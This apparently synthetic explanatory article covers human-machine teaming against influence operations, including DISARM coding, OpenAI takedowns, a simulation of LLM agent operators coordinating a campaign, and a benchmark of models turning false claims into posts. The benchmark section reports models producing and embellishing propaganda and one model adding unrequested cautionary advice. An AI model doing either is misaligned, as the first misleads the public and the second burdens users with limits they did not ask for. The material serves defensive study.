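# Human-machine teaming in defence against influence operations

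## What influence operations and human-machine teams are

An influence operation is a planned and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does, often on behalf of a state. The people who run these operations now use AI to write posts, translate them and imitate voices. Defenders also use AI, mainly because nobody can read all the accounts and messages that might matter. In human-machine teaming, people and machines share this defensive work, depend on each other's results and can pass tasks back and forth.

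European officials use the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which comes from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service. Its fourth report on FIMI threats (EEAS, 2026) defines FIMI as a manipulative, intentional and coordinated pattern of behaviour that threatens values and political processes. States, non-state actors and proxies can be behind it. The definition also describes the behaviour as "mostly non-illegal", which is one reason so much of the defence depends on platforms enforcing their own rules.

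Platforms use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) defines as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, refers to false identities and adds that operators try to evade detection or look authentic. The term only partly overlaps with FIMI. A government that secretly runs fake accounts to sway its own citizens engages in coordinated inauthentic behaviour but not in FIMI, while a state broadcaster can take part in FIMI under its own name.

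Fake accounts may be bots, which post automatically, or trolls, which in this field means accounts that people operate by hand as part of a coordinated effort. Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* that generative AI is blurring the difference. In the Telegram comments they studied from the run-up to Moldova's 2025 election, however, bots and trolls still wrote differently. The distinction matters in practice because a defender who publicly denounces a bot network needs to be sure that people aren't running the accounts by hand.

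### Why defenders look at behaviour

Checking whether messages are true, and removing the false ones, does not distinguish the people running an influence operation from the people they fool. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (van Diggelen, Aidman et al., 2025) describes an example. In April 2024 a man killed six people at a Sydney shopping centre, and accounts on X soon named an innocent university student as the attacker. Preliminary forensic work suggested that at least one of those accounts belonged to a wider influence operation. But a mainstream broadcaster, 7 News, repeated the same false name by mistake, and some of the other accounts later apologised and deleted their posts.

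Influence operators often post things that are true, or at least not demonstrably false. Facebook's security staff found deceptive campaigns that reused real posts to build an audience, and real people who unwittingly shared memes that operators had made. For the company this meant that "content itself isn't a reliable signal" of an influence operation, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*.

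Coordination alone does not define an influence operation either. The same article cites Shannon McGregor, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, who pointed out that political campaigns routinely enlist supporters for coordinated posting. Facebook therefore made the use of fake accounts the deciding test, and Meta says it applies its rules "agnostic of content or ideology". This lets the company avoid judging opinions, but it also means the company does not act on much of the deception by people who post under their real names.

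Tseng and colleagues note that behavioural signals alone cannot separate two bot farms working at the same time, or two coordinated groups working against each other. Investigators have to examine the content to tell them apart.

### DISARM, a shared catalogue of techniques

Defenders need common names for behaviour to compare it across cases. DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) is an open catalogue of such names, modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a similar framework in cybersecurity. Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* describes four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess) that contain 16 tactics, which are the operator's goals at each stage. Under the tactics are 391 techniques, the concrete actions that serve those goals, each with its own code.

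One DISARM technique is T0049, Flood Information Space, which belongs to the tactic Maximise Exposure. DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0049* describes it as filling social media feeds and other sources with a high volume of inauthentic content. The aim may be to steer a conversation, drown out opposing views or make legitimate information harder to find, and the entry lists bots and "patriotic trolls" as effective means. An analyst who suspects flooding might count comments by the hour, look for hours far above the average, and file those counts under T0049 so that a colleague can check them.

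The codes are useful for comparing cases that look different on the surface. Debunk.org, which investigates disinformation, coded one network of accounts on X and one set of manipulated interviews on YouTube, and found two techniques in both. That overlap does not show that the same people ran them, since unrelated operations can use the same techniques. The codes also do not record how many people saw the material or whether it changed their minds. Coding takes judgement, so two analysts can file the same behaviour under different techniques.

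### What makes a machine a teammate

In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the research, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe a scale that runs from interaction to teaming. In interaction, a person uses a machine through an interface and makes the decisions. Teaming is a partnership towards a shared objective, with much closer collaboration and heavy human involvement.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a robotics paper, gives a more exact account. It starts from interdependence, which it defines as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Its example is a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate. This creates a new need, because the person must be able to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an analyst who cannot read half a million comments and has a machine sort them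 needs to know how the machine sorted them and needs some way to correct it.

A dependency is hard if the job cannot proceed without it, and soft if the job could go ahead but would go better with help. Johnson and colleagues give a remark that it has started to rain as one example of soft help. They suspect that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones. In an investigation, a system might report without being asked that forty of the accounts under review were opened in the same week, or an analyst might tell the system that a phrase it keeps flagging is a local joke.

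Three properties make such exchanges possible. Observability means each party shows the others the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the task, and can read the signals they send back. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the others to plan around it. Directability means each can steer the others and accept steering from them, through orders, suggestions or warnings. Designers aim for enough of each property to support the work, but not as much as possible, because a machine that reports everything it does can make the one important line hard to find.

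Van Diggelen and colleagues make much the same distinction. In decision support, AI prepares data and offers advice, and a person decides. In teaming, the division of tasks changes with the situation, so people sometimes work through the analysis themselves and sometimes hand it to the AI. They judged in 2025 that AI had not yet reached the level of teamwork that human teams show.

### In, on and out of the loop

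Teamwork is a separate question from how much say a person has over a particular decision. The usual terms for the latter come from the debate over autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the machine acts, but a person can stop or reverse it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone taking part.

An appeal that a content moderator must decide is an example of a human in the loop. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, covers users' complaints about moderation, but it is debatable whether it requires a person to review every decision on request. Writers on Verfassungsblog (2024) argue that it does not, and that human reviewers would do more good by looking for faults in the automated system as a whole than by correcting one post at a time.

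TikTok uses the other two arrangements. In the first quarter of 2026, its automated systems took down 178.0 million of the 184.0 million videos it removed worldwide, and it reinstated 8.8 million after further review, according to company figures in IT-Online. A moderator who reverses one of those automated removals is on the loop, because the system has already taken the video down. Global Dating Insights reported that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the European Union without human review in the second half of 2025. People were out of the loop for those decisions.

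So the label describes individual decisions better than whole companies, and companies apply it inconsistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the platforms' European filings and found that moderation ranged from mostly automated at TikTok to almost entirely manual at X. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but classed none of their individual decisions as fully automated.

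Putting a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee that they influence the decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a machine's advice already steers the person who approves it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can leave that person well short of meaningful human control. Such control requires people to understand what the system does, be able to change it and answer for it.

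### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose ten accounts comment on a news channel and four of them belong to an influence operation. A detector flags five accounts, three of which are hostile.

| | Hostile | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 4 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are hostile, here 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hostile accounts that the detector flags, here 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. The base rate is the share of hostile accounts in the population, here 4/10, or 40%.

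Real base rates can be far lower. The Moldovan Telegram data that Tseng and colleagues used contain 30,297 accounts, of which investigators had verified 584 as bots, or 1.9%. With the same error rates as before, the imaginary detector would catch three in four of these bots (438) but also flag one in three genuine accounts (about 9,900). Its precision would drop from 0.60 to roughly 0.04.

Precision can also be high simply because most accounts in a dataset belong to the operation. A second dataset in the same study, on a Chinese campaign against the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, holds 617 operation accounts and only 157 ordinary ones. A rule that flagged every account in it would have a precision of 0.80. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, which depends on whether one counts accounts or comments. Bots made up 1.9% of the Moldovan accounts but wrote 14.5% of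 the comments.

### From manual investigation to AI agents

Early takedowns relied heavily on human investigators. In October 2018 Facebook removed pages, groups and accounts that originated in Iran after teams in its elections "war room" had investigated them (Meta, *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran*, 2018). Meanwhile, researchers built machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. In *Machine Intelligence to Detect, Characterise, and Defend against Influence Operations* (2021), Volkova, Glenski and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States presented deep-learning models that sorted misleading and falsified Twitter content in several languages by the intent to deceive. They also measured how fast and how widely such content spread, and how bots and humans reacted to it. Such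 classifiers can label messages far faster than people can, but analysts still had to use the labelled messages to build a case against anyone.

AI agents take over part of that work. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and using tools on its own. Tseng and colleagues built one that picks a DISARM technique, works out what traces the technique would leave in the data, writes and runs the database queries, scores the result and then chooses what to try next. Before that, experts typically had to work through large datasets by hand to match behaviour to DISARM codes. People review the agent's evidence only at the end, which looks more like delegation than teamwork by the standard of Johnson and colleagues. Tseng and colleagues treat the output as leads for human analysts, who still decide which accounts are bots.

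### The scale of the problem in 2025

The European External Action Service (EEAS) detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in 2025. The incidents involved about 10,500 websites and social media channels, and EEAS recorded some 43,000 pieces of content. Operators used AI in 147 incidents (27%), up from 41 incidents in 2024. EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, although they showed signs of coordination with channels it links to Russia or China.

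These figures count only what EEAS looked for and found. EEAS does not monitor every region or language and describes its data as a selective sample. It found 88% of the content on X, partly because X's data are easier to obtain than those of most other large platforms. AI use grew within that sample, but the figures do not show how fast it grew elsewhere. Much of the AI-generated material was poor. Operators put quantity first, ordinary viewers could easily tell that some of the best-known Russian networks' videos were fake, and few people engaged with them.

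## Profiling the attacking team: what its people and its AI systems do

Defenders profile an attacking team to find where they can interfere with it. If the operators depend on a company's AI model, the company can close their accounts. Closing accounts does little against a campaign whose articles come from salaried staff in another country, although those staff might quit if told who they really work for. Both kinds of team can produce the same misleading article, so defenders need to find out who or what did each part of the work.

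### Two opposing teams

Van Diggelen and colleagues model attack and defence as two opposing teams of people and AI systems. Each team acts, watches what happens and adjusts. The effects appear at three levels: the platform, where people repost a false story; citizens, some of whom come to believe it; and the wider physical, social and institutional environment, where believers may protest or stop trusting the police. Events in the wider environment also affect the platform, since a protest or a crime gives people something new to post about.

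In the model, attackers can only post, repost and like, as any user can. Defenders can also press platforms to change their design, regulate them or even ban one. In practice, attackers do more than the model allows. A Russian team that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 ran a think tank in Latin America and, by its own account, sent fake official emails to schools. Still, only defenders can openly set the rules for platforms, though attackers may provoke them into setting bad ones.

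Attackers and defenders also cause harm in different places. Attackers try not to upset the users who spread their messages, so they do little visible damage on the platform. The greater damage comes later, when divided groups turn violent or institutions lose the public's trust, and it is hard to trace back to any one post. Defenders cause immediate harm on the platform when they delete a post or ban an account and the user feels censored. Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that this makes objections to the defence much easier to state than objections to the attack, though they don't think it excuses inaction. Defenders therefore have to justify visible deletions by pointing to harm that few people can see.

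### What happened after Bondi Junction

The false accusation against a student after the 2024 stabbings at Sydney's Bondi Junction shows how the levels connect. "Sonny Dan", the account with suspected links to a wider operation, presented the student's name as an unconfirmed report and stressed that he was Jewish. Throwaway accounts like this one plant a story, and larger accounts then spread it. Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin influencer in Sydney, posted a screenshot of the student's LinkedIn page showing where he worked and studied. Accounts on X and Telegram added the false claim that police sources had confirmed the attacker was Jewish. Several far-right accounts that had first blamed a Muslim switched to blaming the student.

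The student endured about 14 hours of this. Many of the 72,000 mentions of his name came from people trying to correct the story, so the total reflects the whole row, not only the operation. Boikov later apologised, called himself an independent journalist and blamed the police for being slow to name the killer.

The effects then reached Parliament, where both main parties supported a proposed law on misinformation. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that attackers can gain even from this if the public sees the law as an attack on free speech.

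The case shows how a few accounts can draw in bystanders, but not who planned the campaign, if anyone did, or whether AI played any part. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that people can do all of this without AI, but they expect AI to add scale, speed and sophistication.

### The attacker's four functions

Van Diggelen and colleagues gathered ten experts in Adelaide in May 2024 to work out what an attacking team has to do. Starting from the Sydney case, the experts wrote possible functions on sticky notes and sorted them into a hierarchy with four main parts. The hierarchy includes both functions that defenders had already observed and ones the group expected to see soon. Van Diggelen and colleagues call it far from complete.

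Attackers have to develop an organisation and a strategy. They recruit people, train them and pay them enough to stay. They may also build AI systems, which means designing algorithms, collecting data and testing the results. One well-known strategy is to undermine people's ontological security, their sense that their world is stable and that they know their place in it.

When planning a mission, the attacking team looks for people who can help and for openings to exploit. The people may be influencers with a trusting audience, sympathisers who share the cause without belonging to the team, or "useful idiots" who help without knowing it. The openings are usually existing grievances and divisions. Planners also decide how often to repeat a message and on which platforms.

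When the attacking team creates content, it hides who made it by stealing or inventing an identity. It produces text, images or video that stir up emotion, then adds fake likes and reposts to encourage real ones.

Finally, attackers monitor the effects of their operation. They can easily count likes and reposts, but shifts in public belief are harder to measure, and a protest or a political crisis may have had nothing to do with the operation.

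### Who did the work in recent operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, shows in unusual detail how two teams divided these functions. OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Both teams used ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned their accounts.

In Dark Clark, people ran the organisation. The team operated a supposed research body, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader, "Mia Clark". The team's reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing, so OpenAI concluded that the team probably controlled the centre rather than just observing it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The centre's employees in Latin America apparently did not know they worked for a Russian group.

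OpenAI did not tie the operation to a particular Russian agency. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. This may point to a connection, but they could also have been researching a rival. Bogus Bylines looked to OpenAI like the work of a commercial team running a campaign for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the team.

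The Russian team's plans exploited old quarrels. In May 2026, by its own account, it used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose memory still divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

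The two teams differed most in how they made content. The Social Research Center's own staff seem to have produced most of its original material. The Russian team also spread fake audio clips. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to make campaign content.

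The Iranian team gave ChatGPT much more of the writing. The model revised long English articles about the US-Iran conflict, drafted emails offering them to editors, and produced batches of social media comments. The operators wrote their prompts in Persian, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). They published under seven invented names, most with biographies that placed the author in the United States, and gave these authors accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X.

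A third team divided the work differently. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. ChatGPT wrote social media posts that sent readers to the institute's website, but it did not write the articles there. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported that some of those articles were years old or carried the wrong author's name, and that one appeared to be a copy of a Cambridge University Press original.

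Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. These reports are valuable to investigators, but operators who answer to a boss or a paying client have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the team's claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

In all three cases people still ran the front, while the model handled paperwork, editing or promotion. OpenAI judged that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This evidence is incomplete, because OpenAI can only see what operators do with its own models. A team could write its reports with ChatGPT and make its fake audio elsewhere.

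### Whether AI agents can run a campaign alone

Some researchers expect AI to take over far more than paperwork. In *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues defined a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents must also adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need very little human oversight, and be able to operate across several platforms. A botnet that posts the same sentence from a thousand accounts does not meet this definition.

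Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, a simulation study from the University of Southern California and partner universities. They filled an imitation of X with 50 AI agents. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it. In each of 50 rounds, every agent saw a feed of recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share or follow.

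The researchers compared three conditions, and no person chose the operators' actions in any of them. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which agents were their teammates. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds, where they reviewed how their posts had done and each suggested three tactics. A separate AI agent then merged the suggestions into a list of five for everyone to follow.

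| Average over three runs | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Overlap in which posts operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of all original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

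Orlando and colleagues emphasise that, in their simulation, agents that only knew who their teammates were did almost as well as agents that planned together. If that holds outside the simulation, defenders who search for a command channel may find nothing, because the agents can coordinate without one. In their private discussions, the agents also arrived at tactics that human operators already use, such as boosting posts that were doing well and keeping to a common message.

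Some of the improvement may come from the agents being told to cooperate. The researchers describe the conditions as differing only in what the agents knew, but according to their appendix, the prompt for the teammate condition also explicitly told them to coordinate. The baseline was also already high, as operators with only a common goal gave 82% of their re-shares to one another.

The simulation is also small, with only ten operators and three runs per condition. Once nearly all the operators re-share each other's posts, there is little room for further coordination. All the agents, including the 40 that played the public, used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. The spread of the hashtag therefore shows how copies of one model react to each other, which is weak evidence of how people would react. Even in the simulation, better coordination brought more re-shares but did not reach a more varied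 audience.

The ten operators come close to meeting the definition of a swarm given in *Science*. They had identities and memories, adapted to feedback and needed no supervision once the experiment began. But they worked on a single platform. Their posts were also very similar, averaging about 0.9 on a similarity scale where ordinary agents' posts scored about 0.6, so they would be easier to spot than a swarm that varied its content.

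As of October 2026 there was no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale, and people were deeply involved in both OpenAI cases. This is only limited evidence that such swarms don't exist, because a team that runs agents on its own computers with a downloaded model never appears in an AI company's logs, and a good swarm would be hard to recognise from the outside. It seems reasonable to treat autonomous swarms as technically plausible but so far undocumented.

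### How far model refusals limit attackers

AI companies train many models to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals sometimes hinder attackers. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT for a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model's safeguards stopped the attempt. How much a refusal protects the target depends on whether the attacker can simply switch to another model.

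*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently 17 AI models respond when asked to turn harmful claims into social media content. The researchers' system extracts the claims from media outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and drops those that a fact-check finds true. The researchers used four kinds of request, from a plain instruction to write a post to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. Another AI model judged the answers, and its main verdict agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time.

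A model's integrity score is the share of its answers that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. In July 2026, scores ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%, and model size did not explain the gap. The plainest request worked best, so an attacker would not have needed any tricks.

A model might score highly because it recognises harmful claims or because it avoids politics altogether. To distinguish the two, Quelle and colleagues ran two controls. One used 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. The other used 50 well-grounded statements critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

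| Model | Integrity score | Wrote up harmless facts | Wrote up China-critical facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.4% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.7% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 9.3% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's top score came partly from general caution. It often added unrequested advice about journalism, even to harmless facts, and the judge marked those answers as watered down. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash readily wrote about harmless politics but rarely about facts that embarrass China, which suggests censorship. Kimi's provider blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer.

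The score also doesn't measure how models comply. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time but never made a claim worse, and it toned down about a third of the claims. Ministral 14B made claims worse in 62% of its answers, for example by inventing details. An attacker who wants volume might accept either model, but the invented details could do extra harm or make the post easier to debunk.

These refusals are a modest obstacle to a determined attacker, who needs only one model that complies. Several of the low-scoring models, including Gemma 4 31B, are free to download and run in private. The benchmark probably understates the problem, because all its requests were in English and models tend to have weaker safeguards in other languages. It also doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the posts that the models write.

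Refusals also do little to block the tasks that attackers gave ChatGPT in practice. Dark Clark mostly needed its reports written, and Bogus Bylines wanted its English improved and its emails drafted. Editors and office workers ask for the same things every day. A model could refuse every false claim in the benchmark and still help with all of these tasks. Using a hosted service exposed these teams, because investigators could examine many requests together. If stricter refusals drive attackers to models they run themselves, defenders lose that view. A benchmark of refusals can't measure this loss, though the loss doesn't justify letting models write propaganda.

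### Does cheaper production mean more influence?

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, has asked whether cheaper production means more influence. The documented cases mostly suggest that it does not, even though cheaper production lets a team write more posts for the same money.

Bogus Bylines offers the best comparison, because the same team used the same model to produce both articles and comments. The articles got past editors, and OpenAI found almost 100 of them across roughly a dozen small and medium outlets. The mass-produced comments drew little engagement. On the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and grades how far a campaign spreads beyond its starting point, OpenAI rated the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

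A Chinese-origin campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put it in Category 1 and observed little or no engagement with most of its posts. OpenAI wrote in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that this campaign and another against American data centres mattered because they showed operators testing new narratives, not because they appeared to have changed public opinion. Across its investigations, OpenAI found that operations that placed stories in established media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

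Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made a similar point in a 2024 story carried by KQED. He said AI helped operators produce more material and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution. Somebody still had to put the material in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University, however, told NPR that AI made the Iranian team's writing feel authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If so, better language helped with distribution as well as production, because it got the articles past editors. But one of the invented authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before they appear.

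Experiments also suggest that AI can persuade people once it has their attention. Quelle and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic demographic information about its opponent. They cite another in which training and prompting raised models' persuasiveness by more than 50%. But people in a debate experiment have agreed to listen, unlike someone scrolling past a comment from an unknown account.

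Dark Clark had the widest effect and was the first operation OpenAI had ever rated Category 5. Its stories drew fact-checks and official denials in Latin America, including one from the Bolivian government about the water supply. It also relied on human staff for most of its original content. This single case is weak evidence that human writers widen an operation's effect, because a team able to run a think tank probably also has more money and skill than one that posts comments. The denials also don't show that the public believed the stories. CyberScoop notes that even the Iranian articles, which reached real outlets, often drew few comments or reactions.

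Cheaper production has clearly brought more content, and sometimes better access to publishers. No one measured whether people changed their minds in any of these cases. Until someone does, defenders would do better to judge an operation by how it reaches its audience than by how much it posts.

### What to record about an attacking team

A useful profile lists the four functions and notes whether employees, contractors, unwitting helpers or an AI system performed each one. It should name the AI system and the exact task. "Used ChatGPT" could describe a team that used it to write reports or one that used it to write articles, and closing the accounts would hurt these two teams very differently. Where investigators did not see AI in use, they should record only that they saw none, since the team may have used a tool the investigators had no access to.

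For AI agents, the record should include who set the goal, how often a person stepped in, and which of the five swarm properties the investigators observed. Otherwise one analyst may call a set of scheduled posts "autonomous" while another reserves the word for agents that choose their own tactics.

Unwitting helpers should be listed separately from operators. The staff of the Social Research Center may be the best witnesses against the people who deceived them, and a public list that grouped them with Russian operatives would be unfair to them. People who pass on a false story in good faith, as many did after Bondi Junction, should also be kept separate from operators.

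Invented names are worth keeping on file even after a takedown. "Michael Harrison", one of the seven Iranian bylines, had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal. A shared record of such names lets companies use each other's findings.

The profile should list effects by level, with the source for each claim. In the Peruvian case, the operators' report that they emailed schools is one piece of evidence and the newspaper stories are another. A third entry, on whether anyone in Peru or Poland thought differently of Ukraine afterwards, would have to stay blank for now.

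## Dividing the defenders' work between people and AI systems

Defenders have to ask which parts of the work people do and which parts AI does, for their own team as well as for the attackers. Engineers call dividing work this way function allocation, and they have argued about how to do it since the 1950s, mostly for aircraft and control rooms.

### Listing what each side does better

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained 11 statements about what people and machines each did better. According to these statements, known as the Fitts list, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, seeing patterns, improvising, reasoning from examples, exercising judgement and remembering large amounts of information for a long time. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, calculating, doing many things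 at once and storing information briefly before erasing it. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) covers the list's later history.

Taken literally, the method gives each task to people or software, whichever does it better. A defending team would have software count how often 30,000 accounts posted each hour and have a person judge whether a post was satire.

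Parts of the list are out of date. Nobody would now choose a person over a computer to store large amounts of information. Fitts and his co-authors expected this kind of change and warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do.

More fundamentally, the researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and that a machine can therefore take over a task without changing anything else. Automation changes the work that remains, which in turn changes what people are good at. An analyst who sees only accounts that a detector has flagged may gradually forget what ordinary users look like.

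De Winter and Dodou reply that the list works better as a theory than as a design manual. It explains which tasks people end up automating, mainly those that machines do better. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a description, but for a team designing its own work the list is only a starting point, because it leaves out how people and machines pass work to each other.

### Setting a level of automation for each stage

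*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. To choose a level, designers first consider people's workload, their grasp of the situation, their tendency to stop checking, and whether they will lose skills. They then consider how reliable the machine is and how much harm a mistake could do.

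A defending team might let software collect posts around the clock and group similar accounts without human approval. The same software might only suggest how to respond, and a person might have to send every takedown request. Describing the whole arrangement as "70% automated" would not show that people still decide on and send takedown requests, which is what matters most to the users concerned.

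Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, in which case their predictions don't match what people see in practice. The stages in these models also overlap. For example, software that chooses which 50 posts an analyst reads has already influenced the decision, even if the team has set the decision stage to "manual".

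Designers can use the stages as a checklist without trusting the predictions. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers with Trusted Autonomy* (2025) does this for cyber defence. At Level 1, AI agents help junior analysts by grouping alerts and estimating how serious they are. At Level 3, agents run prepared responses to low-risk incidents and pass ambiguous or critical ones to people. At Level 4, they manage the whole recovery after an incident.

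### Asking what each side needs from the other

In their work on interdependence, Johnson and colleagues treat a machine as a partner in a joint activity. For each step of a task, they ask whether one party can do it alone, and what help from the other would make it possible or more reliable. Designers can use the answers to work out what information and controls each side needs.

Here is an invented example. Forty accounts have posted the same slogan, and the team wants to know whether they are fake.

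| Step | What the AI can do | What the analyst can add | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every account using the slogan | Search all posts | Slang and misspellings that the search missed | A way to add search terms |
| Tell fake accounts from party volunteers | Compare posting times and account ages | Knowledge that a party gave its volunteers this slogan | A way to record that fact and rerun the analysis |
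| Write up the evidence | Draft a report | A check against the original posts | A link from each claim to its source |

The table shows that the second step needs both the analyst and the software, and that the software is unfinished until the analyst can correct it. A Fitts list might assign this step to the analyst alone.

An interdependence table takes a lot of work to make, and it needs revising whenever the AI system changes, which now happens every few months. Before Johnson and colleagues published their method, De Winter and Dodou complained that the more detailed alternatives to the Fitts list tended to cover narrow problems, and that researchers had tested many of them only in laboratories.

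*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. Two of the researchers worked there as junior analysts and built an AI agent called the Companion to gather evidence and draft reports. At first the Companion presented its findings as text. The text was correct, but analysts did not want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand.

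The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where the Companion had found its evidence. Analysts had used the Companion on three tickets (records of individual cases) in the four weeks before the change, and they used it on 105 in the following two months. Other things changed over the same period, so the screenshots may not explain all of the increase, but the AI's analysis was no better than before. Analysts had needed a quick way to check that analysis, which the researchers could not have learned from a list of what machines do well.

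### How security operations centres split the work

Influence defenders receive far too many warnings, nearly all of them harmless, and security operations centres have the longest practical experience of this problem. Large organisations receive more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and many leave nearly half of them uninvestigated (Fuchs, 2026, *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

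Security operations centres usually divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 triages alerts, closing each one or passing it to Tier 2. Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 examines compromised machines and hunts for attackers who have not triggered an alert.

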